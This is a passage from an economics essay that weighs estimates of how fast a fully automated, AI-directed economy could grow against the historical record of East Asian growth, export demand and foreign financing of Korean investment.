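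Binder then replaced the workers with robots and computers. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the physical work of about four full-time employees, since it can work nearly all day and night. Every job also needs computing, and he assumes that $425,000 worth of data centre can replace about 130 people. That figure is based on an estimate of the brain's computing power, for which the plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand.

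Most factories could also run longer hours than they do. Binder assumes "emergency utilization" in his main results, meaning every plant runs round the clock, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. The table shows how the growth rate falls as he adds each cost.

| Assumption added | Binder's yearly rate | Growth over a full year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.85 | 134% | 0.8 years |
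| Robots and computing have to be built | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 years |
| Mines and fuel supply need twice the capital | 0.70 | 101% | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 years |

Binder's rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 means growth of 120% over a year, not 79%. They also measure growth in physical output, which he does not convert into gross domestic product because prices would change radically if machines made everything. This makes the comparison with Japan's 9.3% loose, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

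The cost of robots and computing has surprisingly little effect on the top growth rate. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which still doubles the economy in a year and a half. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot factories and data centres together make up about 2% of output. Construction makes up nearly 20%, and machinery, which is 1% of output today, makes up 17%.

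Construction delays matter much more to such an economy than they did to Korea or Japan. In a one-good economy that would grow at a rate *a* with no delays, a wait of *T* years before new capital starts work reduces growth to the *g* that solves

*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gT*).

A two-year wait cuts a growth rate of 0.10 only to about 0.085, but cuts one of 0.80 to about 0.38. Binder assumes average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. A year is not extreme, since most factories take one to two years to build and Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. But Tesla could order its equipment from existing factories, as a Korean mill did when it bought Japanese looms.

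Consumption makes the largest difference. Binder estimates its effect with a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later, and it lowers growth by nearly half. He suspects that real economies would reinvest more than the model implies, because a country or company that reinvested less would soon be much smaller than its rivals. His later essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, somewhat shorter than the doubling time in the last row of the table.

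Even heavy consumption would leave growth well above the world's record. If growth falls in proportion to the share of net output reinvested, an economy with a top rate of 0.59 could grow by 10% a year while reinvesting only about a sixth of its net output. The choice of working hours matters more than Binder's headline results suggest. With plants running their present hours and all the other costs included, his rate is 0.23, or 26% a year. That is well over twice the East Asian rate but below the 30% threshold for explosive growth used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu.

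### How far other data agree

To check whether the American figures are unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He used current working hours and coarser tables with 45 sectors. The growth rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 1.14 in Ireland, with Japan at 0.50 and the United States at 0.54. Binder excludes Ireland, where multinational firms' accounting inflates output, and Britain, whose capital figures look faulty. The other 16 average 0.54, equivalent to doubling every 1.3 years.

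This is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on something peculiar to American industry. The check covers neither South Korea nor China, and Binder has said he couldn't find reliable Chinese data. All 16 countries also use broadly similar modern methods, so the check can't reveal a mistake that affects the whole approach.

Binder revised the post on 9 May 2026 to make the robot and computing sectors more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. The figures above come from the revised version. He says that the appendices, which contain the detailed method and the country check, were produced with heavy help from AI systems and are less polished than the main text.

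Davidson and his colleague Rose Hadshar had already made two rougher estimates in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call the paper a rough research note and ask readers to trust it less than usual.

The first estimate divides the capital American manufacturers used in 2022, $5.4 trillion, by the value they added that year, $2.6 trillion. (The source page mistakenly gives both amounts in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) The result suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. This calculation is close to the one-good formula with full reinvestment and no wear. If new factories started producing as soon as they were finished, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

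Davidson and Hadshar shorten their estimate to a year or less because automated factories could run at night and AI managers might raise output two- to fourfold. But manufacturers also depend on mines, railways and power stations, and the $5.4 trillion figure excludes their capital. Binder's calculation is preferable mainly because his tables include these industries.

The second estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years because robot makers would need new factories, and building those quickly would be expensive. They then lower it to about a year or less because AI would take over the engineering and office work involved in making a robot.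 They give this method less weight than the first.

They are inconsistent about the result. In most places they expect robots to double in about a year, but their appendix ends by saying that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". Doubling every three years means growth of only 26% a year, compared with 100% for doubling every year. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in number about every two years. Like the fast-growing companies that Shulman cites, those industries were small customers of a much larger economy.

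The agreement between the two sets of estimates is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they are not entirely independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting their first method, and Binder's series builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work.

### What full automation assumes

All these rates assume that machines can do every job needed to make more machines, at a reasonable cost. Given that assumption, fast growth is an uncontroversial result in growth theory. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if AI did not speed up research.

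Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen. That may be true of some, but nearly complete automation could still leave a few jobs that only people can do. He answers that displaced workers would move into those jobs. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he says, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers.

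Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings, or about five years at a rate of 0.59. So under Binder's own assumptions, a small remainder of human work would stop the fastest growth within a few years unless AI took over that work too. The twentyfold figure also holds only if former accountants and drivers could do whatever jobs remained, wherever they were needed. If those jobs required a rare skill, workers would run short sooner.

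Binder's calculation starts only once AI systems match people across all kinds of work, and he writes that current systems are not close to doing so. A reader who shared his interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That reading is fair, because the von Neumann rate is the maximum growth rate for an economy with given methods, and most economies grow far more slowly than their maximum.

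### Changing the recipes

The calculation also assumes that every sector keeps using the same materials and equipment per unit of output as in 2017. Firms chose those inputs when labour was expensive and machines were relatively cheap to finance. Robots would reverse this, so firms would probably change how they produce things.

Factories without people need fewer offices, canteens and personnel departments. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that removing these would raise the top growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. This estimate includes a more detailed treatment of delays but does not allow for mining becoming more expensive. Firms could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year.

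Older production methods could raise the top growth rate further if robots make labour cheap, because they use more labour and less machinery. A steel mill in 1947, for example, employed more people and less machinery per tonne than one in 2017. Binder calculates that the American economy's free-labour von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947, as firms replaced workers with equipment. When he lets the model use methods from five different years, with various combinations of the other changes, he gets a top rate between 1 and 2 per year, which would mean doubling every four to eight months.

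The saving on offices is the most believable part of this. The rest depends on long extrapolations, as Binder acknowledges. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods similar enough to compare with those in the older tables, and economists' estimates of how easily firms can replace machines with workers come from small changes in wages. He also didn't recalculate the effect of more expensive raw materials for the new mix of recipes. Still, he is probably right that fixed recipes make his first estimate too low in this respect, because firms facing very cheap labour would have strong reasons to abandon methods designed to save it.

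### A scarce machine inside an average

Averages are a bigger worry than fixed recipes. Each of Binder's sectors combines many products, so a sector's average can look fine even when one essential product is very hard to make. Advanced chips are the most likely example.

A reader commenting on the first post suggested that doubling the output of advanced chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that his calculation described an economy already organized for fast growth, not today's economy trying to speed up. In that economy, he argued, chips would be a small share of the capital even at pessimistic prices, and firms could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He also doubted that chips would delay the transition, but he hadn't looked closely and might have missed the problem because chips were "hidden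 within a larger sector".

The reader doubted that money alone could rapidly expand such a complicated industry. He thought chips might become the obstacle after perhaps the fourth doubling, even if they didn't delay the first.

Binder's answer applies to an economy that is already growing steadily. If chip plants took two years longer to build than everything else, an economy growing at a rate of 0.59 would expand 3.3-fold in those two years, so firms would have to start 3.3 times as many chip plants as they would without the delay. The economy could support that because data centres make up only 0.5% of output. In the third part of his series, Binder gives chip plants and similar factories extra time to start running after construction, and the top growth rate barely changes. But he also assumes that AI eliminates all permitting time and completes each stage of building as fast as anyone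 has yet done it.

The answer is weaker for the first few years, when nobody has ordered the plants in advance. Chip capacity is already short. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that his company's output, rather than electricity, is the bottleneck in building more AI computing. It attributes chipmakers' caution partly to high costs and long lead times, and partly to memories of overbuilding in earlier booms. Guaranteed demand could overcome the fear of overbuilding but would do less to shorten lead times.

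*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, another online post, makes the objection more specific. The most advanced AI chips require lithography machines that only ASML makes and that cost about $300 million each. Relying on a single supplier wouldn't lower the von Neumann rate if ASML's factories and suppliers could be copied as fast as other industries. Binder's data can't show whether this is possible, because his capital figures assign every machinery maker the average for its broad industry.

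The same post argues that chipmakers have to run real wafers through a plant to find out why some chips fail, because thousands of steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands. Better AI might reduce the number of trials, but each one would still take time. Spending more on plants can fully make up for that time only if the lessons from the first plant carry over to the rest, which seems likely for many lessons but not all.

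### Imported parts in American recipes

The equations set trade to zero, but their data on what each industry buys come from 2017, when American factories used many foreign parts and machines. The tables count all of an industry's purchases, imported or domestic, so the calculation doesn't treat imports as free. It assumes that a closed economy could make each imported item with the same materials and equipment that American firms use for goods in the same category.

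This assumption is reasonable for ordinary steel or cement, but less safe for goods that American firms don't make at all, such as ASML's lithography machines. Price differences can also cause errors. A dollar's worth of electric motors from a low-wage country may contain more copper, and take more machine time to produce, than a dollar's worth of American motors. The tables then understate the equipment a closed economy would need to replace the imports.

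This is a bigger problem for one country trying to do without trade than for the whole world, which already has the factories that make America's imports. A calculation for the world would include those factories' recipes. Binder ran the calculation one country at a time, but the OECD tables he used for his country check record trade between industries in different countries. They could therefore support something close to a world calculation, at least for the economies with good data on capital.

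## Whether fast growth needs foreign buyers

Binder assumes in the calculation that every industry will find buyers for what it makes. Korean manufacturers in the 1960s had less reason to worry about finding buyers, since they could sell almost any number of shirts abroad at the going price. In the early 1980s, economists began to ask what would happen if every poor country relied on the same foreign buyers.

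### If every poor country exported like Korea

William Cline (1982), in *Can the East Asian model of development be generalized?*, considered what would happen if all developing countries exported manufactured goods as intensively as Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Small countries trade a larger share of their output than large ones do, and richer countries export more manufactures than poorer ones, so he started from a statistical norm for a country of a given size and income. In 1976 the four East Asian economies exported 4.4 times as much as the norm predicted.

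Cline then supposed that every other developing country exported at the same intensity. Some Latin American countries would have had to export about twenty times as much as they did. Developing countries together would have sold 7.5 times as many manufactures to rich countries. Their share of rich countries' import market would have risen from 17% to 61%, according to Mayer's *The Fallacy of Composition* (2003), a review of the debate for the United Nations' trade and development body. These figures are consistent if rich countries kept buying as much from one another as before, so that their total imports more than doubled.

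Cline expected rich countries to protect an industry once imports from developing countries passed 15% of domestic sales. In his exercise, industries above this threshold accounted for about 80% of the manufactures that rich countries bought from developing ones. He concluded that the East Asian model could not spread to every developing country.

The economist Gustav Ranis rightly objected that the threshold was arbitrary. He also pointed out that countries industrialize at different times, and that those with plenty of land export fewer manufactures. Oleh Havrylyshyn argued that exporters spend what they earn. During the 1970s, rich countries' sales to developing countries had grown in step with their purchases from them. Cline accepted that extra imports would create some export jobs, but in different industries. Shirtmakers who lost their jobs would gain little from new ones in aircraft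 factories, and might still vote for a tariff.

Robert Rowthorn repeated the exercise in 1997 with these criticisms in mind. He found that developing countries outside the East Asian four would have exported three times as much to rich countries in 1990. If their incomes per head also doubled while rich economies grew by 40%, their share of the manufactures sold in rich countries would rise from 2.1% to 11.9%. Rowthorn thought rich countries could absorb this increase smoothly only while their own output and investment were growing.

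### What happened after 1980

In a 1984 book, Cline used past data to estimate which industries rich countries tended to protect, and he reached a milder conclusion. He found that developing countries could expand their manufactured exports by 10 to 15% a year without provoking much protection. Export growth of 30% a year, about Korea's rate from the early 1960s to 1980, would be much riskier if all developing countries attempted it.

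Cline (2008), in *Exports of Manufactures and Economic Growth*, compared this speed limit with a quarter-century of trade. The review is also a chapter in Spence and Leipziger (2010), *Globalization and Growth*, which gives the inflation-adjusted growth rates below.

| Yearly growth of manufactured exports | 1962–1980 | 1980–1990 | 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 developing economies together | 12.7% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
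| Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | 16.7% | 10.6% | 7.0% |
| China | 6.1% | 14.4% | 16.2% |

The total stayed within Cline's limit even though China exceeded it from 1990, partly because growth in the original East Asian four slowed. But the case that worried him in 1982 never fully arose. Of the 17 developing economies that exported the most manufactures in 2004, only four had reached the ratio of exports to output that the East Asian four averaged in 1980, and three of those were from the East Asian four themselves.

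Cline's forecast of protection did badly. Developing countries supplied about 12% of the clothing sold in the United States in 1981, 34% in 1995 and 53% by about 2003. By then, 20 of the 21 leading groups of imported goods had passed the 15% threshold. Import shares in several groups were high enough for his 1984 model to predict new barriers, but rich countries phased out their quotas on textiles and clothing by 2005. Cline gives much of the credit to international trade agreements. Sales between developing countries did little to relieve the pressure, as the share of the 20 largest exporters' exports going to rich countries fell only from about 59% in 1980 to 55% in 2004.

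Cline then raises a simpler limit that needs no protection at all. If other suppliers' sales don't shrink, the fastest a group of exporters can expand is

growth of the market ÷ the group's share of the market.

American spending on clothing was likely to grow by about 2.25% a year, so exporters who already supplied half of it could expand by 4.5% a year if they captured all of that growth. On the same assumption, a newcomer with 1% of the market could in principle grow a hundred times as fast as the market. Korea was in the newcomer's position in 1962. The world as a whole supplies its entire market, so its sales grow exactly as fast as its purchases. An AI-directed sector would likewise have less room to outgrow its market as it supplied more of what people buy.

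### Falling prices and displaced rivals

Worsening terms of trade can hurt exporters even without tariffs. Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1958 that a country's terms of trade could fall so far that growth left it poorer. Nothing that severe seems to have happened to exporters of manufactures. Mayer's review includes an estimate by Prabirjit Sarkar and Hans Singer that developing countries' export prices fell by about 1% a year relative to rich countries' between 1970 and 1987, while the imports that their export earnings could buy grew by 10% a year.

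Part of that price fall came from metals, and economists disagree about how much of it remains when metals are excluded. The losses also varied greatly between countries. In trade with the European Union from 1979 to 1994, the terms of trade for manufactures worsened by less than 1% a year for East and South-East Asia, but by about 5% a year for the least developed countries, which sold simpler goods. UNCTAD's *Competition and the Fallacy of Composition* also finds signs of weakening prices, especially for goods that need little skill to make, but no clear trend towards growth that makes exporters poorer.

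The world as a whole has no terms of trade, because it buys everything it sells, but its industries still face relative prices. If AI-directed factories increased the supply of machines much faster than miners could increase the supply of copper, the price of machines would keep falling relative to copper.

Poor countries may also take export customers from one another. Ghani (2006), in *Export Promotion Policies and the Crowding-out Effect in Developing Countries*, tested for this in 19 developing countries between 1991 and 2000. The test compared changes in each country's share of world exports with changes in each rival's, across the country's ten main product groups. A rival's gain coincided with a loss for the country in only 16 of 342 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce, and with a gain for the country in 68. As a group, the 19 countries took export share from Western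 Europe.

A country can lose market share without selling less if the market grows, so the test can't show that European factories lost orders. But it does suggest that exporters in developing countries could advance together because richer producers held much of the market. AI-directed firms could also advance together as long as human-run firms held a large share of sales.

Will Martin's 1993 model is closer to the case of the whole world growing at once. He raised manufacturing productivity by 10% in one developing region at a time, then in all of them together. Each region's exports rose by about 16% either way, and each gained slightly more when all expanded, because it could buy the others' goods more cheaply. Cline objects that a 16% rise is a very small test of a strategy under which Korea's exports grew by 30% a year. Martin's model also assumes full employment. But unlike Cline's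 1982 exercise, it accounts for the fact that countries producing more can also buy more.

### How much of the demand was foreign

Export figures overstate the importance of foreign buyers because they count the full price of a radio, including its imported parts, while national output counts only the value that local firms and workers add. This is how manufactured exports in Hong Kong and Singapore could average 146% of output in 2004. Manufactured exports were equal to 25.5% of Korea's output in 1980, and China had reached about the same level by 2004. Japan sold only about a tenth of its output abroad during its boom, counting exports of every kind.

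Robert Koopman, Zhi Wang and Shang-Jin Wei estimated that only about half the value of China's manufactured exports came from inside the country before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Japan imported mainly raw materials for its exports, so more of their value was added at home. Korea imported many parts as well as materials, so its domestic share was probably between China's and Japan's.

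If half the value of China's exports in 2004 was added in China, foreign buyers of manufactures paid for about an eighth of the country's output. These sales grew unusually fast from 2000 to 2004, by about 20% a year. An eighth of output growing at 20% adds 2.5 percentage points to growth, over a quarter of the official rate of roughly 9%. This is a generous estimate of the direct effect, because the export share was smaller in 2000, but it leaves out what workers in export factories spent in local shops.

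Investment was a much larger source of demand. In developing East Asia, a group dominated by China, investment was about 39% of output in 2003, compared with about 18% in Latin America, although some of it was spent on imported machines. Both regions faced the same world market. Cline suggests that East Asia's rising exports were as much a consequence of high investment and fast growth as a cause of them.

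Measuring how much foreign trade adds to demand also requires subtracting imports from exports. Korea imported more than it exported in most years before the mid-1980s, which means that Korean households, firms and government together bought more than the country produced. Korea therefore had no overall shortage of domestic demand for foreign buyers to fill, but it did need to export to earn foreign currency for machines and oil.

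China's case changed after 2000, when its exports exceeded its imports by a growing amount. Cline calls this a new, macroeconomic version of the fallacy of composition. All countries can increase their exports at the same time, but they can't all run surpluses. China could run one only because other countries, above all the United States, ran deficits and borrowed to cover them.

### Selling machines to machine-makers

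A closed economy has to buy all of its own output. Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German socialist, argued in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that capitalism could not do this and keep growing. Workers spend their wages, and owners spend part of their profits on themselves. They want to invest the rest, but first they have to sell the goods in which that profit is tied up. Workers have no wages left to buy these goods, and the owners have decided not to consume them. Luxemburg concluded that the buyers must be people outside the capitalist system, such as peasants, craftsmen and colonized peoples, and that capitalism could no longer grow once it had absorbed them all.

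Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, a Ukrainian economist, had already published the opposite view in the 1890s, and Luxemburg attacked it in part of her book. He argued that industries can buy one another's machines, so total output can grow even while people consume less, provided the industries expand in the right proportions. In a 1905 book he imagined an extreme case in which machines have replaced every worker but one, who operates them all to make more machines and luxuries for the owners.

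Suppose, for example, that machines worth 200 produce goods worth 100 a year, nothing wears out, and AI supplies whatever labour new machines need. In the first year, households buy 80 of the output and firms buy the other 20 as new machines. After that, households keep buying 80 a year and firms buy the rest.

| Year | Machines at the start | Output | Households buy | Firms buy as new machines | Growth of output |
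|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 220 | 110 | 80 | 30 | 10% |
| 3 | 250 | 125 | 80 | 45 | 14% |
| 4 | 295 | 147.5 | 80 | 67.5 | 18% |
| 5 | 362.5 | 181 | 80 | 101 | 23% |
| 6 | 464 | 232 | 80 | 152 | 28% |

Firms sell everything they make without any outside buyer. In year 3, for example, sales bring in 125. Firms pay 80 of this to households, who spend it, and use the remaining 45 to buy machines from one another. The machines that serve households stay at 160, so every new machine is used to make more machines. Growth approaches 50% a year, the fastest this economy could grow if households bought nothing.

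Tugan-Baranovsky was right about the arithmetic. Luxemburg treated the profits set aside for investment as goods that needed a separate buyer, but the investment is itself a purchase. Most later economists, including Marxists such as Nikolai Bukharin, sided against her. But she also asked why owners would keep making machines only to make more machines, and the table doesn't show why they would.

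The growth in the table is also fragile. Suppose that in year 4 firms order machines worth 45, the same as the year before, instead of 67.5. Even if households still spend 80, total sales are 125, and about 15% of the economy's capacity stands idle. Firms with idle machines have good reason to order fewer the next year. Evsey Domar, an American economist, described the problem in 1946. A new machine adds to spending once, when a firm buys it, but adds to capacity for as long as it lasts. Investment therefore has to keep rising to keep every machine busy, by 50% every year in this example.

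### Who would buy the output of AI-directed industry

A reader of Binder's first post asked much the same question as Luxemburg. If output doubles every month, the reader wrote, "who is buying a car every other day?" The reader argued that everything an economy makes ultimately serves some person who wants it, so as long as people stay in control, growth should be limited by how fast they come to want more.

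Another reader replied by comparing such growth to a computer game in which a player lands on an alien planet and builds factories that build more factories, whether or not the local animals want anything the factories make. This is Tugan-Baranovsky's argument without even the one worker he left in it. It answers the doubt about whether such growth is physically possible. But the question was about a world that people still control. In the game, people are either the animals, who control nothing, or the player, whose reasons for building are unexplained.

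The first reader made that objection and got the better answer that companies or countries might build factories to outdo one another, commercially or militarily, and that some people might want to remake the world to suit an ideology or a religion. None of these aims has a natural limit, but the reader thought they were special cases rather than the ordinary economic growth that forecasters seemed to have in mind.

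Like foreign buyers, governments can buy what a country's households do not want, and they have often done so in huge quantities, especially in wartime. Binder's example of rivalry involves two equal countries whose economies could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the productive capacity of the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would therefore have a strong reason to match its neighbour's investment.

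Rivalry between companies is a weaker reason to keep building, because a company needs paying customers. If every firm builds plants to win a larger share of a market that isn't growing, most of them will lose money. Chipmakers are already slow to expand, partly because they fear this.

Ordinary consumption could also absorb more than the question about cars suggests. In Binder's estimate that allows for consumption, the economy grows at a rate of 0.32 a year, and both output and consumption rise about 25-fold over ten years. American output per head is about four times the world average, so bringing everyone up to the American level would take up the first four or five years of growth.

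After that, the limits on demand that Clancy raised would start to matter, and people would have to want new things or much better versions of old ones. Cline estimates that American spending on clothes rises about 0.6% for every 1% rise in income. People could spend some of the remaining income on larger homes, medical care and travel, though nobody has seen how people spend an income that rises 25-fold in ten years.

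### When consumers' incomes lag behind

People can buy these things only if they have the money. A third reader of Binder's post worried that competition from robots would lower wages while the AI buildout raised the prices of energy and materials. High returns on AI might also push up interest rates, which would hurt indebted households and firms outside the boom.

High interest rates are part of what gets people to save in a fast-growing economy, so on their own they needn't stop the growth. Falling wages are a more serious problem. Someone in Mali might want a refrigerator but be unable to buy one if her income comes from work that robots do more cheaply. The robots' owners wouldn't make up for the lost sales, because they would want only one or two refrigerators each even if they could afford thousands.

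The example above shows why such owners might still invest for a time. By year 6 the economy could produce goods worth 232, so if the machine factories could switch to consumer goods, people could consume nearly three times as much as in year 1. If households had instead kept buying 80% of output, their purchases would have risen only to about 129. Investing in this way postpones consumption, which makes sense for anyone who expects to want the goods later.

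Investing in machines that make other machines is less worthwhile for owners who already have all they want and expect no new customers. The value of these machines depends on future orders, which depend on someone eventually paying for a finished product. If owners doubt that anyone will, they may cut their orders long before the economy reaches any physical limit. Hammond's warning that profits would collapse if the owners of capital put all their income into more capital is best read as describing a possible failure of incentives. That failure would depend on who receives the income from AI-directed industry.

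Demand could keep growing if households owned shares in the AI-directed sector, if governments taxed it and paid the money out, or if falling prices let people buy more with less. Governments could also buy much of the output themselves. Any of these would work in a closed economy, but most would need political decisions, and there would be little time to make them if the economy doubled every year or two.

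Foreign buyers spared Korea some of this difficulty. When home demand was weak, a Korean firm could try to sell more abroad, where customers' incomes didn't depend on Korean wages. In a closed economy, if firms all cut their orders for machines at once, only households and governments could make up the loss.

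## How much of the investment foreigners financed

South Korea paid for machines and oil with American aid and foreign loans as well as exports. The aid and loans let it invest more than it saved. The gap between investment and saving is called foreign saving, and it equals the current-account deficit, which is imports minus exports, adjusted for interest, earnings and gifts that cross the border. For example, a country that produces 100 and consumes 82 saves 18. If it invests 25, foreigners must lend or give it the other 7.

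### Korea's aid and loans

Korea depended most on foreigners before its boom began. Aid, mainly American, averaged nearly $300 million a year in 1955–59 and reached 16% of national product in 1957, according to *External Debt and Macroeconomic Performance in South Korea* (Collins and Park, 1989). Little of it was machinery; food, raw materials and other consumables made up 77% of aid in the 1950s, according to K-Developedia, an online archive on Korean development. Such aid can still help a country invest by freeing its own resources, but Korea's economy grew only moderately in those years.

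Aid to South Korea averaged $210 million a year in 1960–64, or about 8% of national product. Koreans saved only 3.3% of national product in 1962, so foreigners probably paid for well over half of investment when the first five-year plan began.

Japanese money followed in 1965, when Korea and Japan signed a treaty restoring relations. Japan promised $300 million in grants and $200 million in cheap government loans over ten years, an average of $50 million a year, or about a ninth of what Korea invested in 1965. Commercial lenders soon provided far more. Annual loans from abroad rose from $183 million in 1966 to $787 million in 1971, according to Frank, Kim and Westphal (1975), in *Foreign Capital and the Exchange Rate Regime*. The government guaranteed many of the loans, and the cost of borrowing was negative after inflation. K-Developedia's *Korea's Financial Control and Foreign Capital Mobilization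 in 1950s–70s* lists infrastructure, fertilizer plants and heavy industry among the uses of the foreign money.

The averages below come from yearly figures in Collins and Park (1989), in *Savings and Investment*. The chapter prints the 1969 deficit as 1.34% of national product, but its figures in won imply 7.34%, so the averages use 7.34%. The columns don't add up exactly because of small statistical discrepancies.

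| Korea | Investment, % of national product | Domestic saving, % | Foreign saving, % | Foreign share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–69 | 22.6 | 17.8 | 4.2 | 19% |
| 1970–74 | 26.0 | 19.5 | 6.5 | 25% |
| 1975–79 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 1980–84 | 29.1 | 24.4 | 4.7 | 16% |

Over the twenty years, foreigners financed about 18% of Korean investment. The share was about 35% in 1971 and 1974, and roughly zero in 1977. By 1986 Korea had a surplus of nearly 5% of national product and was paying off its debts.

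The 19% foreign share of Korea's investment in 1965–69 understates outside help. Grants count as income in the current account, so Korea's measured saving includes some of the aid it received. Aid still averaged $110 million a year in this period. If all of it was grants, counting it as foreign financing raises the share to about 29%.

### Japan and China

Foreign saving financed almost none of Japan's investment over the boom as a whole. Japan's current account moved between small deficits and small surpluses in the 1950s and early 1960s and was mostly in surplus after that. The World Bank lent Japan money for steelworks, dams and the first bullet-train line, but these loans were small compared with what Japanese households and firms saved.

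China was a net lender. In *Foreign Capital and Economic Growth*, Prasad, Rajan and Subramanian (2007) add up current accounts over 1970–2004 and over two shorter periods within those years, and China has a surplus in all three. On this measure, China's saving more than covered its investment, so foreigners financed none of it on net.

China nevertheless received a great deal of direct investment, which is money that foreign companies spend on building or buying businesses they control. Between 1970 and 2004 it received almost as much as a group of other fast-growing developing countries combined. Net foreign saving is the money coming in minus the money going out, so it can be zero even when direct investment is large. Suppose a foreign company brings in $100 million to build a factory, and China's central bank buys those dollars and puts them into American government bonds. Net foreign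 saving is then zero, and China's own saving has in effect paid for the factory, although foreigners own it.

China gained mostly the company's designs, managers and customers from this exchange. By the mid-2000s, firms with foreign owners or partners accounted for more than half of its exports. *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (Schroth 2016) finds that direct investment also tends to go to the developing countries that grow faster. That doesn't show which causes which, since companies have good reason to build where growth is already fast. Prasad and colleagues found only weak evidence that such investment goes with faster growth once they allowed for other differences between countries.

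### Whether fast growers borrow more

The standard case for foreign finance implies that countries with the best prospects should borrow the most, but data from the last decades of the twentieth century show nearly the opposite. The argument, as Bosworth and Collins (1999) put it, is that poor countries have little capital per worker, and foreign money lets them add to it faster than their own saving would.

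Joshua Aizenman, Brian Pinto and Artur Radziwill (2004) calculated a "self-financing ratio", which compares the capital a country could have built from its own saving with the capital it actually had. They found that developing countries had financed about 90% of their capital stock themselves, and that countries with higher ratios grew faster in the 1990s.

In *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, Gourinchas and Jeanne (2007) studied 69 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. They used a standard growth model to predict how much each country would have borrowed, given its starting capital and productivity growth, if it could borrow freely at a fixed world interest rate. The model predicted that productivity catch-up would lead the average Asian country to borrow 81% of its 1980 output for investment alone. Actual net inflows were 12.5%. Africa's productivity fell behind, so the model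 predicted that it would send capital abroad, but it received more than 40%. South Korea invested 32% of its output with almost no net inflow, while Madagascar invested 2.8% and received inflows of 6% of output a year.

The choice of years makes Korea look more self-reliant than it was, because it had already done much of its borrowing by 1980 and its surpluses in the late 1980s offset its deficits early in the decade. In the published version of the study, Gourinchas and Jeanne (2013) trace the general pattern to national saving. Fast-growing countries saved so much that they needed little foreign money, and their governments often built up large foreign currency reserves as well.

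Prasad and colleagues compared growth in income per head with current-account balances in up to 59 non-industrial countries from 1970 to 2004, allowing for starting income, life expectancy, trade policy, government budgets and institutional quality. Countries whose balance was higher by 1% of output, meaning they used less foreign saving, grew about 0.1 percentage points faster. Among countries that invested heavily, those that relied less on foreign capital grew about one percentage point a year faster.

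The pattern was absent in the 1970s, when Korea borrowed most heavily, and it was reversed in rich countries and in countries leaving communism. It also disappears once the comparison accounts for domestic saving, which suggests that saving matters and foreign money has little effect either way. Saving may in turn result from growth. Collins and Park estimate that Korean households spent 88% of any income they expected to last but only 55% of temporary income, so a boom that repeatedly exceeded their expectations would by itself have raised saving.

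These studies show that a country can grow very fast while financing nearly all of its investment from its own saving, but they can't show that foreign finance is useless, let alone harmful.

A rough calculation suggests the same for Korea. Suppose it had received no foreign saving from 1965 to 1984 and ended up with 18% less capital. Using the weight of 0.3 that Gourinchas and Jeanne give capital in output, output would have been about 6% lower (0.82^0.3 ≈ 0.94). Lower output would also have reduced saving, eventually bringing the loss to about 8%, which is less than half a percentage point of growth a year over twenty years.

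### Why a small inflow can matter

That calculation wrongly treats a dollar in the 1960s as interchangeable with its value in won. Koreans could save more won by eating less rice, but they needed dollars to buy Japanese looms. In 1959 Korea's exports were worth less than 1% of its output and its imports about 10%, a gap it could sustain only because of American aid.

Collins and Park report that imports made up between 38% and 48% of the cost of Korean investment. If 43% was typical, a project costing 100 needed 43 in foreign currency, and foreign saving supplied 18 of that, or about two fifths. If Korea had lost that money and could neither export more nor cut its other imports, investment would have fallen by about 42% rather than 18%. Under the same formula, output in 1984 would then have been between 15% and 21% lower, a loss of roughly one percentage point of growth a year. This estimate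 probably overstates the loss for the 1970s, when exports were growing fast, and understates it for the first few years, when there were hardly any exports.

Foreign loans also protected investment in bad years. After oil prices rose in 1973, domestic saving fell from 24% of national product to 20% in two years. The government chose to borrow abroad, and investment rose from 26% to 30%. Collins and Park call the role of foreign capital "critical", which seems fair for these episodes.

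Even so, money from abroad was not enough to produce fast growth. Relative to its size, Korea received far more of it in the 1950s than in the 1970s, yet grew more slowly in the earlier decade. K-Developedia attributes this partly to the government, which kept the currency overvalued to get the most from the aid and so discouraged exports.

The world as a whole can't run short of foreign currency, since it has no foreign suppliers to pay. It could still run short of the machines that a single country would use foreign currency to buy, and it would have no outside lender if its own saving fell.

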